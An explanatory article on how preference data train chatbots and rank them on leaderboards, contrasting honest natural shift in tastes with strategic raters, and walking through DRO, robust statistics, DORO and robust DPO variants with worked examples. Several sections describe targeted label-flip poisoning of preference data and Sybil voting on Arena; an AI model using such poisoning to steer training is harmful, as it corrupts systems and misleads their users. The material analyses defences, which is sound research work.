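# Why robustness to natural preference shift does not protect against strategic raters

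## How preference data is used, and two ways it can mislead

Preference data show which of two answers a person judged better, or whether a person gave a single answer a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Companies use these data to train AI chatbots, partly because people often find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Public leaderboards use the data to rank competing systems. A rater is anyone whose judgement enters the data, whether a paid annotator, a user who presses a feedback button or a visitor who votes on a leaderboard.

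Preference data can mislead in two ways. Tastes, questions and user populations can change naturally, until old judgements, though honest, no longer describe the people a system serves. A rater can also submit judgements meant to steer the result. Methods that keep a system working through natural change assume the recorded judgements are sound and prepare for people whose preferences differ from them. A strategic rater makes the recorded judgements unsound, so these methods don't reliably protect against strategic raters, though they may help by accident.

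### From one comparison to a trained model

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg for a soft yolk. Answer A is "six minutes, then cold water". Answer B spends four paragraphs on the chemistry of egg white and mentions the six minutes near the end. The rater picks A. The developer stores the prompt (the user's question) with A marked as preferred and B as rejected. If the two answers are swapped, so that B is marked as preferred, researchers call it a label flip.

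Projects offer raters different choices. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how chatbots should use what they remember about a person, gave raters a five-point scale from "A much better" to "B much better". Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models. During the period that *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) covers, the site had four buttons: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad.

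To learn from thousands of such records, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model. Each answer has a hidden score *r*, and the gap between two scores fixes how often people prefer one answer to the other:

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}$$

The expression on the right is the logistic function, written σ, applied to the gap between the scores. If the scores are equal, people prefer A 50% of the time. If A scores one point higher, they prefer it 73% of the time, and if it scores two points higher, 88%. Under this model, then, the lower-scoring answer still gets some votes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes observed preferences as a noisy reflection of underlying strengths.

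To build a reward model, which scores answers, the developer takes a language model, adds a small final layer that outputs a single number, and trains the whole model to score preferred answers above rejected ones. Training minimises the loss, −log σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the rejected answer). The loss is 0.31 if the preferred answer scores one point higher and 1.31 if it scores one point lower. The developer then trains the chatbot by trial and error to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for straying far from the original chatbot. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

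Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization*, drops the separate reward model and trains the chatbot on the pairs themselves. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{q(y_w)}{q(y_l)}\right)\right], \qquad q(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

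Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* the preferred answer and *y_l* the rejected one. π_θ is the probability the model being trained gives an answer, and π_ref is the probability under a copy frozen before training. The ratio *q* measures how far training has raised or lowered an answer's probability. The constant β sets how strongly the method keeps the model close to the frozen copy, and 𝔼 is the average over the dataset. At the start, *q* is 1 for both answers and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the short egg answer and halves that of the long one, then with β at 0.1 the loss falls to 0.63.

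Each training step makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the step is larger when the model ranks the pair the wrong way round according to the label, which helps if the label is right but does harm if it is wrong. If the model already puts answer A ahead by one point, a correct record of that pair has weight 0.27, while a flipped record pushes the model in the opposite direction with weight 0.73.

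Neither loss depends on who made a judgement or why. The derivation of DPO treats the comparisons as samples of people's real preferences. Jian and Yang (2026) add in *TPO* that standard DPO also assumes that preferences at the time of use match those in the training set. Natural shift violates this second assumption, because the data no longer match current preferences. Strategic raters violate the first by misreporting their preferences.

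### Natural preference shift

Natural preference shift is a change in prompts, in the mix of people or in their tastes that isn't a deliberate attempt to mislead the system. Jian and Yang divide it into three levels: the proportions of different groups in the population, the questions each group asks, and the probability that a member of a group prefers one answer to another for a given question. Any of these can change while the others stay the same.

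The mix of groups using ChatGPT has changed a good deal. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* reports that, among users whose first names suggest a gender, the share with typically feminine names rose from 37% in January 2024 to 52% in July 2025. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that the share of messages from people over 35 rose by more than ten percentage points within a year in France and Czechia. These figures measure users and messages, not opinions, so the changes matter for training only where the groups judge answers differently. A mismatch can also exist from the time the data is collected. *PLURAL* (2026), which presents a preference dataset gathered across countries, criticises an earlier dataset, PRISM, for leaning heavily towards the West.

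Prompts shift when people find new uses for a system. After OpenAI released a new image tool in April 2026, messages about making, analysing or finding media rose to 7.8% of the total. A reward model trained only on comparisons of written answers would have to score material unlike anything in its training data.

At the remaining level, people judge the same pair differently over time. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, attribute such drift to changes in the environment and to social influence. Sometimes raters change their minds because they have tried the answer. For example, a rater who wants a soft-boiled egg might approve of an answer that recommends six minutes, then rate it lower after finding that the yolk has set. Participants in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) often revised their ratings, especially of accuracy and relevance, after acting on a chatbot's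 answer.

The largest body of evidence on changing judgements comes from Chen and colleagues, who examined 1,260,967 Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They kept only pairs of models with fixed versions, so model updates could not explain changes in the votes. In fourteen pairs that visitors judged often in both years, the share of "both are bad" votes rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. The same voters became harsher over time, and new voters were harsher from the start. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024. This evidence suggests that a thumbs-down is more susceptible to drift than a choice between two answers.

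It is less clear how much tastes themselves change. *PRISM-X* (2026) followed up with people who had described in 2023 how they wanted an AI to behave. By September 2025, daily use among them had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, but 92% agreed that their old description still reflected their preferences. This need not conflict with the Arena votes, since someone can still want accurate answers but have a stricter standard for accuracy.

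### Mistakes without a purpose

Raters also contradict themselves for no good reason. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* had ten participants repeat 75 comparisons after three days, and they preferred the same answer 68% of the time. A rater with stable preferences who has an independent 20% chance of error each time would show the same rate of agreement (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) reports that one annotator in PRISM scored the same answer to the same question 87 on one occasion and 54 on another.

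Developers can't easily tell a rater's slip from a change of mind. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) repeatedly asked more than 400 people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney. On average, participants changed their answer to the same pair 6–20% of the time, and more often on pairs with many competing considerations. Some participants seemed to simplify their rule over the sessions, while others wavered with no visible pattern. A training method should follow a considered change of view and ignore changes caused by fatigue, but the developer sees the same altered label in both cases.

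Random label noise, in the strict sense, means mistaken judgements that occur independently of what the system will learn from them. Its effect is mild. If 73% of people prefer A in a pair, and one label in five is reversed at random, A wins 64% of the recorded comparisons. The apparent score gap shrinks from 1 to about 0.57, but A is still ahead, and more data makes that lead more certain.

Carelessness does not always meet this definition. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a comparison site run by the French government, warns that some voters may not read both answers, or may judge by length, tone or formatting. Random clicks add noise, but voters who reward length all bias the results in the same direction, even without planning to, and more votes of the same kind will not cancel that bias.

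### Raters with a purpose

A strategic rater chooses judgements for their effect on the result instead of simply reporting an opinion. Strategic raters can have quite different aims, and a defence built around one aim may not work against another.

Some saboteurs want the trained system to behave in one particular way. In *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) treat this as an optimisation problem in which the attacker looks for the smallest set of labels to flip so that the model trained on the altered data ends up within a set tolerance of a chosen behaviour. The prompts, answers and number of records stay the same. In a variant, the attacker may flip at most a fixed number of labels. Deliberately altering or adding training data in this way is called poisoning. Other saboteurs poison data only to make a system worse.

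*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) assumes that each self-interested rater has their own scoring of possible answers and wants the finished system to do well by that scoring, not to break it. Someone who mildly prefers short answers, and expects other raters to favour long ones, may vote for the shorter answer every time, even when they prefer the longer one. In the paper's model, these raters answer consistently, as a person with different tastes would, rather than flipping labels one by one. A training rule is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting their preferences in this way, whatever the other raters report.

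A single voter has little influence on a large leaderboard, but a hundred accounts voting together may have a lot. The accounts may belong to a coordinated group, or to one person whom the system counts as a hundred people (a Sybil attack). Chen and colleagues note that Arena's voter identifiers come from network addresses, so one person with several addresses appears as several voters. Saboteurs and self-interested raters can both use multiple accounts to gain influence.

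Yang, Xu and Lai (2026) observe in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* that existing robust versions of DPO mainly address random noise or distribution shift. A reader therefore learns very little from the word "robust" in a method's name without knowing what the method is robust to.

### Three questions that separate shift from strategy

Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, distinguish two branches of statistics by whether the change comes before or after training. Distributionally robust optimisation guards against changes that occur after the model is chosen, while robust statistics tries to correct for contamination that entered the data beforehand. Li, Diakonikolas and Diakonikolas (2025), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Adversarial Data Contamination*, consider both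 in sequence. Data from a clean population is contaminated, the model is trained on the resulting sample, and the population has shifted by the time the model is used. They model the contamination and the later shift separately. On a leaderboard, calculating the ranking takes the place of training.

Timing alone does not distinguish natural shift from strategic manipulation. Old comparisons can stay in a training set long after the raters have changed their minds, the problem Son and colleagues work on, so natural shift can also be in the data before training starts. Blanchet and colleagues mention malicious actors who manipulate the data given to a finished model.

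Strategic attacks differ from natural drift in that someone chooses the change knowing something about the method. Statisticians have long worked with a weak form of contamination, in which a fixed share of the population is replaced by something unknown before the sample is drawn. In the stronger form that Blanchet and colleagues describe, an adversary inspects the sample first and then replaces up to a given share of it with anything. With 1,000 comparisons and a share of 2%, the adversary can read all 1,000 before choosing the 20 whose replacement would do the most damage. Users whose tastes drift don't inspect the sample. Real attackers fall somewhere between these users and the adversary, since a person pressing a feedback button may know only that it has some influence on training.

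The effect of flipped comparisons depends on whether they are spread out or aimed at one topic. Suppose twenty of those 1,000 comparisons concern one medicine. Flipping 2% of the dataset at random will reverse, on average, fewer than one of the twenty. A rater who can choose which 2% to flip can reverse all twenty, and the system will learn the opposite of what people think about that medicine while 98% of the dataset stays correct.

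A shift concentrated on one model is suspicious but doesn't prove manipulation, because honest opinion about a single medicine can also change overnight when news of a side effect comes out. Concentration also affects which corrections can work. Chen and colleagues found that the growing harshness of Arena voters was largely common to all models, so they could estimate it from other models' pairs and subtract it, which reduced the average monthly rise from 1.40 percentage points to 0.19. A campaign of votes against one model would barely affect the pairs without that model, so the same subtraction would not remove the campaign's effect.

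## Ten ratings, two opposite corrections

Suppose a developer asks ten people to rate, from 0 (just the answer) to 10 (as much as possible), how much explanation they want with the answer to a simple question, such as how long to boil an egg. Nine say 0 and one says 10. The chatbot can have only one setting for everybody, and each person's loss is the squared gap between that setting and what the person really wants. At a setting of 3, the loss is 9 for someone who wants 0 and 49 for someone who wants 10.

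The single 10 may come from a person with unusual tastes, and next year's users may include many more like them. It may also be a false rating from somebody who wants to make the chatbot long-winded. A developer worried about a change in users should move the setting towards the 10, and a developer worried about false ratings should move it away. Statisticians have a well-developed method for each of these corrections.

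### Four settings from the same ratings

Call the setting θ, and let *p* be the share of the total weight that falls on the 10. The weighted average cost is

$$(1-p)\,\theta^2 + p\,(10-\theta)^2 = \theta^2 + p\,(100-20\theta)$$

Ordinary training counts every rating equally, so *p* is 0.1 and the loss is θ² − 2θ + 10. This is lowest at θ = 1, the mean of the ten ratings.

Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the setting with the best worst-case result over a set of data distributions near the observed one. A simple way to build the set is to let an imaginary opponent change how much each rating counts, up to a cap. If the cap is twice the normal share, the opponent can set *p* anywhere from 0 to 0.2. For any setting below 5, the term 100 − 20θ is positive, so the opponent does most harm by choosing 0.2. The loss is then θ² − 4θ + 20, which has a minimum of 16 at θ = 2. Above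 5, the opponent would set *p* to 0, and the loss would be θ², which is more than 25. DRO with a cap of two therefore gives 2.

If any rating can weigh up to five times its normal share, *p* can reach 0.5. The loss is then θ² − 10θ + 50, and the best setting is 5. Raising the cap further changes nothing, because at 5 the loss is 25 for both kinds of people, so the opponent gains nothing by moving weight between them.

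We can also get both results by averaging only the ratings with the highest losses. With a cap of two, the opponent in effect keeps only the half with the highest losses, which is the 10 and four of the 0s, and their mean is 2. With a cap of five, the opponent keeps only the top fifth, which is the 10 and one 0, and their mean is 5. The average loss over the share α of the data with the highest losses is called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR, and the cap equals 1/α.

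The other method, robust statistics, reduces the influence of the unusual rating. In sorted order, the fifth and sixth ratings are both 0, so the median is 0. A trimmed mean that drops the lowest and highest ratings averages the eight remaining 0s, so it is also 0.

### Who gave the 10?

Whether any of these settings is good depends on the users. The table shows the average loss for each setting under three different assumptions about them.

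| Setting | Method | The 10 is fake; everyone wants 0 | The 10 is real; such people stay a tenth of users | The 10 is real; such people become half the users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Median or trimmed mean | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| 1 | Mean | 1 | 9 | 41 |
| 2 | DRO, cap of two | 4 | 10 | 34 |
| 5 | DRO, cap of five | 25 | 25 | 25 |

If the 10 is fake, the median is exactly right and the most cautious DRO setting is the worst of the four. If the 10 is real and such people become half the users, the ranking reverses. The setting of 5 has a loss of 25 in every column, so no change in the mix of these two kinds of people can make it worse. But the developer takes that loss even if the 10 is fake and nobody wanted a long explanation.

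The ten ratings are the same in all three columns, so nobody can tell from them which column applies. More ratings of the same sort wouldn't resolve this, because a hundred 10s among a thousand ratings could come from a real minority or from one person with a hundred accounts. The developer needs other information, such as the history of the account that gave the 10, or a fresh sample of people recruited in a way that an attacker could not influence.

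This information need not be conclusive. Suppose the developer thinks the 10 is fake with probability *q* and, if it is real, expects such people to become half the users. The expected loss is then lowest at θ = 5(1 − *q*). A developer who is 60% sure that the 10 is fake should choose 2, one who is 80% sure should choose 1, and only one who is certain should choose 0. A developer who picks a method without considering fakes is still implicitly assuming a value of *q*.

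Preference data usually consist of choices between answers, but the difficulty is the same. A person who really prefers the four-paragraph answer about eggs and a saboteur who flips the label on that pair leave identical records. If a reward model already favours the short answer, either record has a higher loss than one that agrees with the model. DRO would therefore give both more weight, while a method that discards high-loss records would remove both. Robust statistics is also harder to apply when a pair has only one verdict. A developer can compare ten verdicts on a pair with the majority, but can check a single verdict only against what the model has learned from similar pairs.

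### Planning for the worst, or assuming the best

In general form, DRO solves

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q\in\mathcal{B}}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta,Z)]$$

Here ℓ is the loss, *Z* is a data point and 𝓑, called the ambiguity set, is the set of distributions the developer wants to be ready for. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, credit Herbert Scarf with pioneering the approach in 1958, in a study of how much stock to order when only the mean and variance of demand are known. The term "distributional robustness" first referred to the opposite side of the problem. According to the same paper, the statistician Peter Huber coined it in 1981 for methods that cope with outliers, which are data points far from the rest.

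Blanchet and colleagues write the natural strategy of robust statistics as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\min_{Q\in\mathcal{R}}\;\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\ell(\theta,Z)]$$

where 𝓡 is a set of distributions that the data might have followed before somebody contaminated them. The developer looks for the cleaned-up version of the data that a single setting fits best.

In the ten-ratings example, changing the inner "max" to "min" moves the best setting from 2 to 0, even though the data and the set of distributions stay the same. With "min", the developer chooses the most favourable weighting allowed by the cap of two. For any setting below 5, that weighting has *p* = 0, so the cost is θ², which is smallest at θ = 0.

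Blanchet and colleagues justify the difference by the order of events. A change that comes after the developer has chosen a model may hit the model's weak points, so the developer should assume the worst. Whoever contaminated the data acted before seeing the developer's response, so the developer can be somewhat optimistic about undoing the damage. This argument is weaker if the attacker knows the developer's rule. An attacker who knows that the developer will take a mean can work out in advance what a false 10 will do. It therefore makes sense to judge a robust estimator by the worst contamination an attacker could choose against it.

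The median can itself be written as a min-min problem. Blanchet and colleagues report a result by Jiang and Xie in which the developer may choose any positive weights whose reciprocals add up to *n*², where *n* is the number of ratings. For a given setting, the best weights are inversely proportional to the ratings' distances from the setting. The weighted sum of squared distances then equals the square of the average distance, which is smallest at the median.

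A developer can also correct ratings by moving them, with a penalty that depends on how far each one moves. *Automatic Outlier Rectification via Optimal Transport* (Blanchet, Li and colleagues, 2024) explains that the choice of penalty matters a great deal. If the penalty is the square of the distance, shifting one rating by ten points has a penalty of 100 and shifting ten ratings by one point each has a total penalty of only 10, so the correction with the smallest penalty shifts every rating a little, including the honest ones. If the penalty is the square root of the distance, the same two corrections have penalties of about 3.2 and 10. The correction with the smallest penalty now moves a few ratings a long way towards the rest and leaves the others alone. This suits a developer who believes that a few ratings are false and the others sound, but it erases a real minority just as effectively.

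### How much false data an estimate can take

Huber's model, from 1964, is the weaker form of contamination, in which false data enter before anyone draws the sample:

$$\bar{P} = (1-\varepsilon)\,P_\star + \varepsilon H$$

Each rating has a probability ε of being false. True ratings come from the true population *P*⋆, and false ones come from an arbitrary distribution *H*. If ε is 0.1, a sample of ten ratings has a 35% chance of containing no false ones and a 26% chance of containing two or more. The attacker can choose the false ratings but not which people's ratings they replace.

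Adversarial contamination, the stronger form, removes that limit because the attacker sees the sample before changing it. With ten ratings and ε at 0.1, the attacker can change one rating, either turning an honest 0 into a 10 or turning the only honest 10 into a 0. In the second case the developer sees ten 0s, and DRO that reweights the ratings gives 0 at any cap because there is no 10 left to weight. So even a developer who only wants to protect minorities from later shifts has reason to worry about false data.

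The breakdown point is the smallest share of false data that can push an estimate arbitrarily far. Suppose the rating scale has no upper limit and an attacker enters one rating of *M* among nine 0s. The mean is *M*/10, which the attacker can make as large as desired, so the mean's breakdown point is one rating in ten, or 1/*n* in general. DRO with a cap of two has the same breakdown point but gives *M*/5, twice the error. The median of ten ratings stays at 0 with four false ratings, because the six remaining 0s fill both middle places. A fifth false rating takes one of those places and the median becomes *M*/2, so its breakdown point is one half. The trimmed mean fails earlier, at two false ratings in ten, because it drops only one from the top.

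On a real scale that stops at 10, nothing can go arbitrarily far, and one false rating among ten moves the mean by at most 1. The breakdown point still shows how many people the median disregards. If four of the ten people honestly want 10, the median remains 0 and the average cost is 40, whereas the mean of 4 would cost 24. A developer who adopts the median for protection against four liars also accepts that four honest dissenters will have no influence. (The median has a separate attraction for self-interested raters, who gain little from exaggerating under it.)

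### What outliers did to DRO in practice

DRO is attractive because it can protect groups without knowing who belongs to them. If every group makes up at least a share α of the population, no group's average loss can exceed the average loss over the fraction α of the data with the highest loss. Reducing that average therefore lowers the limit on every group's loss. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2021), in *DORO*, tested DRO on real data and found that it often did worse than ordinary training, even for the groups it was supposed to help.

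The clearest experiment by Zhai and colleagues used COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether a person will commit another offence within two years. DRO was less accurate than ordinary training, and its accuracy fluctuated during training. They then trained an ordinary model and deleted the 200 records with the highest loss. They did this five times, which cut the training set from 5,049 records to 4,049. On the reduced set, DRO was accurate and stable. When they flipped 20% of the remaining labels at random, ordinary training got only slightly worse, but DRO again became erratic and much less accurate.

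The random flips are more convincing evidence than the deletions, because the researchers knew the flipped labels were wrong. The deletions removed a fifth of the data using a rule that cannot distinguish errors from unusual people, as Zhai and colleagues acknowledge. Neither step involved an attacker. Random errors were enough to disrupt a method designed for natural shift, because it gave more weight to data that was hard to fit.

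Their remedy, also called DORO, sets aside the share ε of each training batch with the highest losses and applies DRO to the rest. With ε at one tenth, DORO drops the single 10 from the ten ratings, and the setting is 0 whatever the cap. If two of the ten ratings are 10s, DORO drops only one. Each of the nine remaining ratings has a normal share of 1/9, so a cap of two raises the other 10's share to 2/9 and the setting is 2.2, where plain DRO would give 4. DORO therefore discards one 10 as false and doubles the weight of the other, though the two ratings are identical.

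In the main experiments, Zhai and colleagues measured each model's accuracy on the group where it was least accurate. CelebA contains photographs of faces, and the task was to detect blond hair. CivilComments contains online comments, some of them toxic.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | DRO (CVaR) | DORO (CVaR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 68.8% | 68.2% | 69.1% |
| CelebA | 53.9% | 66.4% | 72.2% |
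| CivilComments | 64.6% | 63.9% | 68.0% |

The gain on COMPAS is tiny, and on CivilComments the error ranges of DRO and DORO overlap. CelebA gives the strongest support. Even there, plain DRO had already raised the worst group's accuracy by more than twelve points, though it cut average accuracy from 95% to 83%. DORO's average accuracy on CelebA also varied less than DRO's from one pass through the data to the next, with a standard deviation of 4.0 points, compared with 11.5 for DRO and 0.7 for ordinary training.

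Zhai and colleagues trained without group labels, but their results depended on group labels in separate validation data, which they used to pick the best model and the best values of α and ε. They tried several ways of choosing these without the labels, but none was satisfactory. On CelebA, accuracy on the worst group was highest with ε at 0.005, and accuracy fell when ε was too large.

Their theory shows why small groups are hard to protect from contamination. One of their bounds on the worst group's loss can never fall below

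$$\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}$$

where σ² is a ceiling on the average squared loss. With 1% false data, this is 0.6σ if the smallest group is half the population, 3σ if it is a tenth, and 30σ if it is a hundredth. The average loss in the whole population cannot exceed σ, so for the smallest group the guarantee says very little. An upper bound doesn't prove that such a group will do badly, but it leaves the developer without a promise that it won't.

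*Contextures* (Zhai, 2025), a later doctoral thesis, is more pessimistic about the whole approach. It concludes that good performance under a shift in the data is extremely hard to achieve and that reweighting samples usually does not work as expected.

### Combining the two protections

Researchers have since tried to protect against false data and later shifts at once. Each combined method needs an assumption that separates false data from unusual data, and these assumptions differ.

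The simplest assumption is that false data are rarer than the smallest group worth protecting. Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination*, extend the trim-then-reweight idea to models that predict which patients will die or relapse sooner. In these models, the loss for one patient depends on the others, so the developer can't just sort the losses and discard the largest. In their simulation, 90% of the training data came from a majority, 8% from a minority with a different pattern of risk, and 2% from outliers. They scored each model by the share of patient pairs it put in the right order, where guessing would score 0.5. A standard model scored about 0.55 in the worse-off group. Reweighting without trimming fluctuated widely. With ε set at 5%, their method was stable and scored close to 0.70.

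The value of ε has to lie between the 2% of outliers and the 8% minority, and 5% does. With a minority of 1% and the same ε, the trimming could have removed the whole minority. On real records of breast cancer patients, to which Kim and colleagues added artificial outliers, the linear version scored 0.61 in the worst group, against 0.57 for ordinary DRO and 0.56 for a model protected only against outliers. On a second medical dataset it scored 0.631 against 0.626 for DRO, a difference much smaller than the variation between runs. The artificial outliers came from a fixed recipe that reversed the predicted risks of some patients. An attacker who knew about the trimming could instead submit false records with moderate losses, which would each do less harm but would not be trimmed.

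Other methods use a direct description of normal data. *Distributionally Robust Federated Learning with Outlier Resilience* (2025) covers training on data that stay with many separate owners. In a test on census records, its method treats people with unusual capital gains as potential outliers and reduces their influence, using an estimate of the mean of the clean data. The paper reports better accuracy for a racial minority without a loss of overall performance. But a record of a large capital gain may be genuine, and the designer has decided beforehand that unusual capital gains are suspect while a racial minority deserves protection. Huang, Lei and Shi (2026), in *Robust Learning via Nested Distributionally Robust Optimization*, warn that existing methods may mistake unusual but valid examples for harmful ones. Their own method first reduces the influence of statistically suspicious examples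 and then guards against changes such as rotated images. This suits cases where the expected shift alters each example a little. If the shift is the growth of a minority, the first step may also reduce the influence of that minority's members.

Nietert, Goldfeld and Shafiee (2023), in *Outlier-Robust Wasserstein DRO*, assume a limit on spread. They measure change by the Wasserstein distance, roughly how far the data would have to move on average to turn one distribution into another. Turning the ten ratings into ten 0s means moving one rating by ten points, which is a distance of 1. Their modified distance ignores the share ε of the data that would have to move farthest, so with ε at 0.1 the distance is 0, and "everyone wants 0" counts as a possible truth behind the ratings. They then optimize for the worst case among the possible truths that also satisfy a limit on variance.

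The result depends heavily on that variance limit. Li and colleagues argue that the method without any allowance for small movements turns into a variant of CVaR, which keeps the points with the highest losses and drops the easiest ones. Applied to the ten ratings with ε at 0.1, this would discard one of the 0s and give 1.1, further from 0 than the plain mean. However, the formula they criticise does not show the variance limit. If honest ratings can have a variance of at most 1, the remaining eight 0s and one 10 cannot be the truth, because their variance is 9.9. The limit also rules out any population in which between about 1% and 99% of people want 10 and the rest want 0, so a developer who imposes it assumes in advance that a real minority of a tenth does not exist.

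Li and colleagues treat the two problems separately, so their method reduces to ordinary robust learning if there is no shift and to ordinary DRO if there is no false data. Where training needs an average over the data, they use a robust estimate of the mean. To protect against the later shift, they penalize large coefficients in the model. They prove that under adversarial contamination the error grows at most in proportion to √ε, where ε is the fraction of false data, so four times as much false data doubles the bound.

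The guarantee covers only models that score an example by a weighted sum of its features, which excludes the neural networks behind chatbots. The clean features must have limited variance, and the shift may change features but not labels. The loss must grow no faster than in proportion to the size of the error, and squared loss grows faster than that. On a scale without an upper limit, an opponent with a small movement budget ρ could move a share *s* of the ratings by a distance ρ/*s*. If the setting and the ratings all start at 0, this adds ρ²/*s* to the squared loss, an amount that grows without limit as *s* shrinks.

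If the loss is the plain gap instead, the opponent can add at most ρ at any setting, and the best setting for the ten ratings is the median, 0, for any budget. The two protections no longer conflict, but only because this form of DRO does not move the setting towards the person who wants 10.

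## Training that withstands changing preferences

Researchers have built distributionally robust optimization (DRO) into language model training to protect against natural preference shift, and it often helps in their experiments. The survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that these methods start from the observed comparisons. They differ in how they measure distance from those comparisons and in which parts of a comparison may change.

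### Two robust versions of DPO

*Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) applies DRO to DPO in two ways. Each record *z* consists of a prompt, two answers and a label. The ambiguity set is a ball of radius ρ centred on the observed records, meaning that it contains every distribution within distance ρ of them. A radius of 0 gives ordinary DPO.

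KLDPO measures distance by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the weights that two distributions give to each record. The imaginary opponent can change how much a record counts but cannot invent new records. Xu and colleagues approximate the worst case by giving each record a weight proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(\frac{\ell_i-\bar\ell}{\tau}\right)$$

where ℓ̄ is the average loss and τ controls how strongly the weights favour hard records. In the egg example, training lowered the loss on a record that prefers the short answer to 0.626, and a flipped record would have a loss of 0.765. With τ at 0.1, one of the values in the paper's experiments, the flipped record gets four times the weight of the other, whether it comes from a saboteur or from someone who really likes long answers. (When Yang and colleagues compare KLDPO and WDPO with their own defences against targeted flips,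 they too describe KLDPO as giving more weight to records with above-average loss.)

WDPO uses the Wasserstein distance, so the opponent can also alter the records themselves. Finding the worst alteration exactly is impractical for a large language model. Xu and colleagues instead add a penalty to the DPO loss:

$$\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert\nabla_z\,\ell(z_i;\theta)\rVert^2}$$

The gradient measures how quickly the loss changes as a record changes slightly. In practice, the change is to the embedding, the list of numbers that represents the text inside the model. The penalty is large if a slightly different wording would change the loss a lot, so training favours models that respond smoothly. The mathematical result behind this shortcut assumes that the radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is the number of records.

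Both methods need more data than ordinary DPO, at least in theory. For a simplified class of models, Xu and colleagues prove that the error in the trained parameters shrinks in proportion to *n*^(−1/4), compared with *n*^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. Halving the error bound takes sixteen times as much data, rather than four times as much. They leave open whether a better analysis would narrow the gap.

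In one experiment, Xu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a small language model, on preferences that mostly rewarded text expressing fear, then tested it on preferences that increasingly rewarded anger. DPO did best when the test resembled the training data but got much worse as the two diverged, while WDPO and KLDPO remained stable. They also trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model and tested it on public benchmarks. KLDPO raised its score for following instructions from 0.62 to 0.75 and for hard mathematics from 0.03 to 0.22, but its score for multi-step reasoning fell from 0.44 to 0.36.

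### Changing prompts and uncertain labels

*Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović, 2025) presents a method for keeping a model's quality when people start asking about different things. It measures change by total variation, the share of the total weight that must move to turn one distribution into another. For each small batch of comparisons, the algorithm finds the most harmful weights within a maximum total variation, called the radius, and trains on those. In a batch of ten with a radius of 0.2, it moves all the weight from the two easiest comparisons to the hardest, which then counts for 0.3 instead of 0.1. Applied to the ten ratings, this would give a setting of 3.

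A reward model was trained on 400,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench, a collection of pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. A radius of 0.2 raised average accuracy from 72.3% to 72.9%, which is within the variation between runs. Accuracy rose from 66.8% to 71.4% on reasoning but fell from 45.0% to 42.5% on difficult chat questions.

Kim, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, argue that developers have good control over prompts and answers, whereas uncertainty about what people prefer remains however much data they collect. Their method, DPO-PRO, varies only the probability *q* that people prefer answer A to answer B in a given pair. The opponent can replace *q* with any probability *p* that satisfies

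$$(p-q)^2 \le \rho\,q(1-q)$$

If seven of ten raters prefer A and ρ is 0.1, the opponent can lower the probability from 0.70 to about 0.56. This discourages the model from being confident about pairs that divide people. If all ten raters agree, *q*(1 − *q*) is 0 and the opponent can change nothing. The same happens when a pair has only one verdict, so DPO-PRO accepts that verdict as ordinary DPO does. DPO-PRO therefore treats ten colluding raters the same as ten honest raters who agree. For more caution, Kim and colleagues suggest replacing a probability of 1 with something slightly lower, but this makes the method equally cautious about every such pair.

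The DPO-PRO experiments added noise by mixing each true preference probability with its opposite. The main measure was how often a reward model scored the trained model's answer above the dataset's preferred one. When the opposite made up 30% of the mix, none of the three DPO-PRO versions beat ordinary DPO on this measure. At 60%, the version with ρ at 0.1 won 24.1% of these comparisons and ordinary DPO won 21.8%. The labels at that level are wrong more often than right, so a method that learns less from them has an advantage. Without noise, the same version won 27.2% and ordinary DPO won 29.8%.

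### TPO and its three radii

TPO, which Jian and Yang published in October 2026, has a separate radius for each of their three levels of shift. The group radius limits how far group proportions can move. Their training data had six groups with shares of 40%, 25%, 15%, 10%, 7% and 3%, so a radius of 0.2 would let the smallest grow to 23%. The prompt radius limits changes to each prompt's embedding. The label radius, *r*, limits the probability that a pair's recorded label is reversed.

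At each training step, the algorithm nudges the prompt embeddings in the direction that raises the loss. It then gives more weight to groups with high losses and updates the model using the altered embeddings and new group weights.

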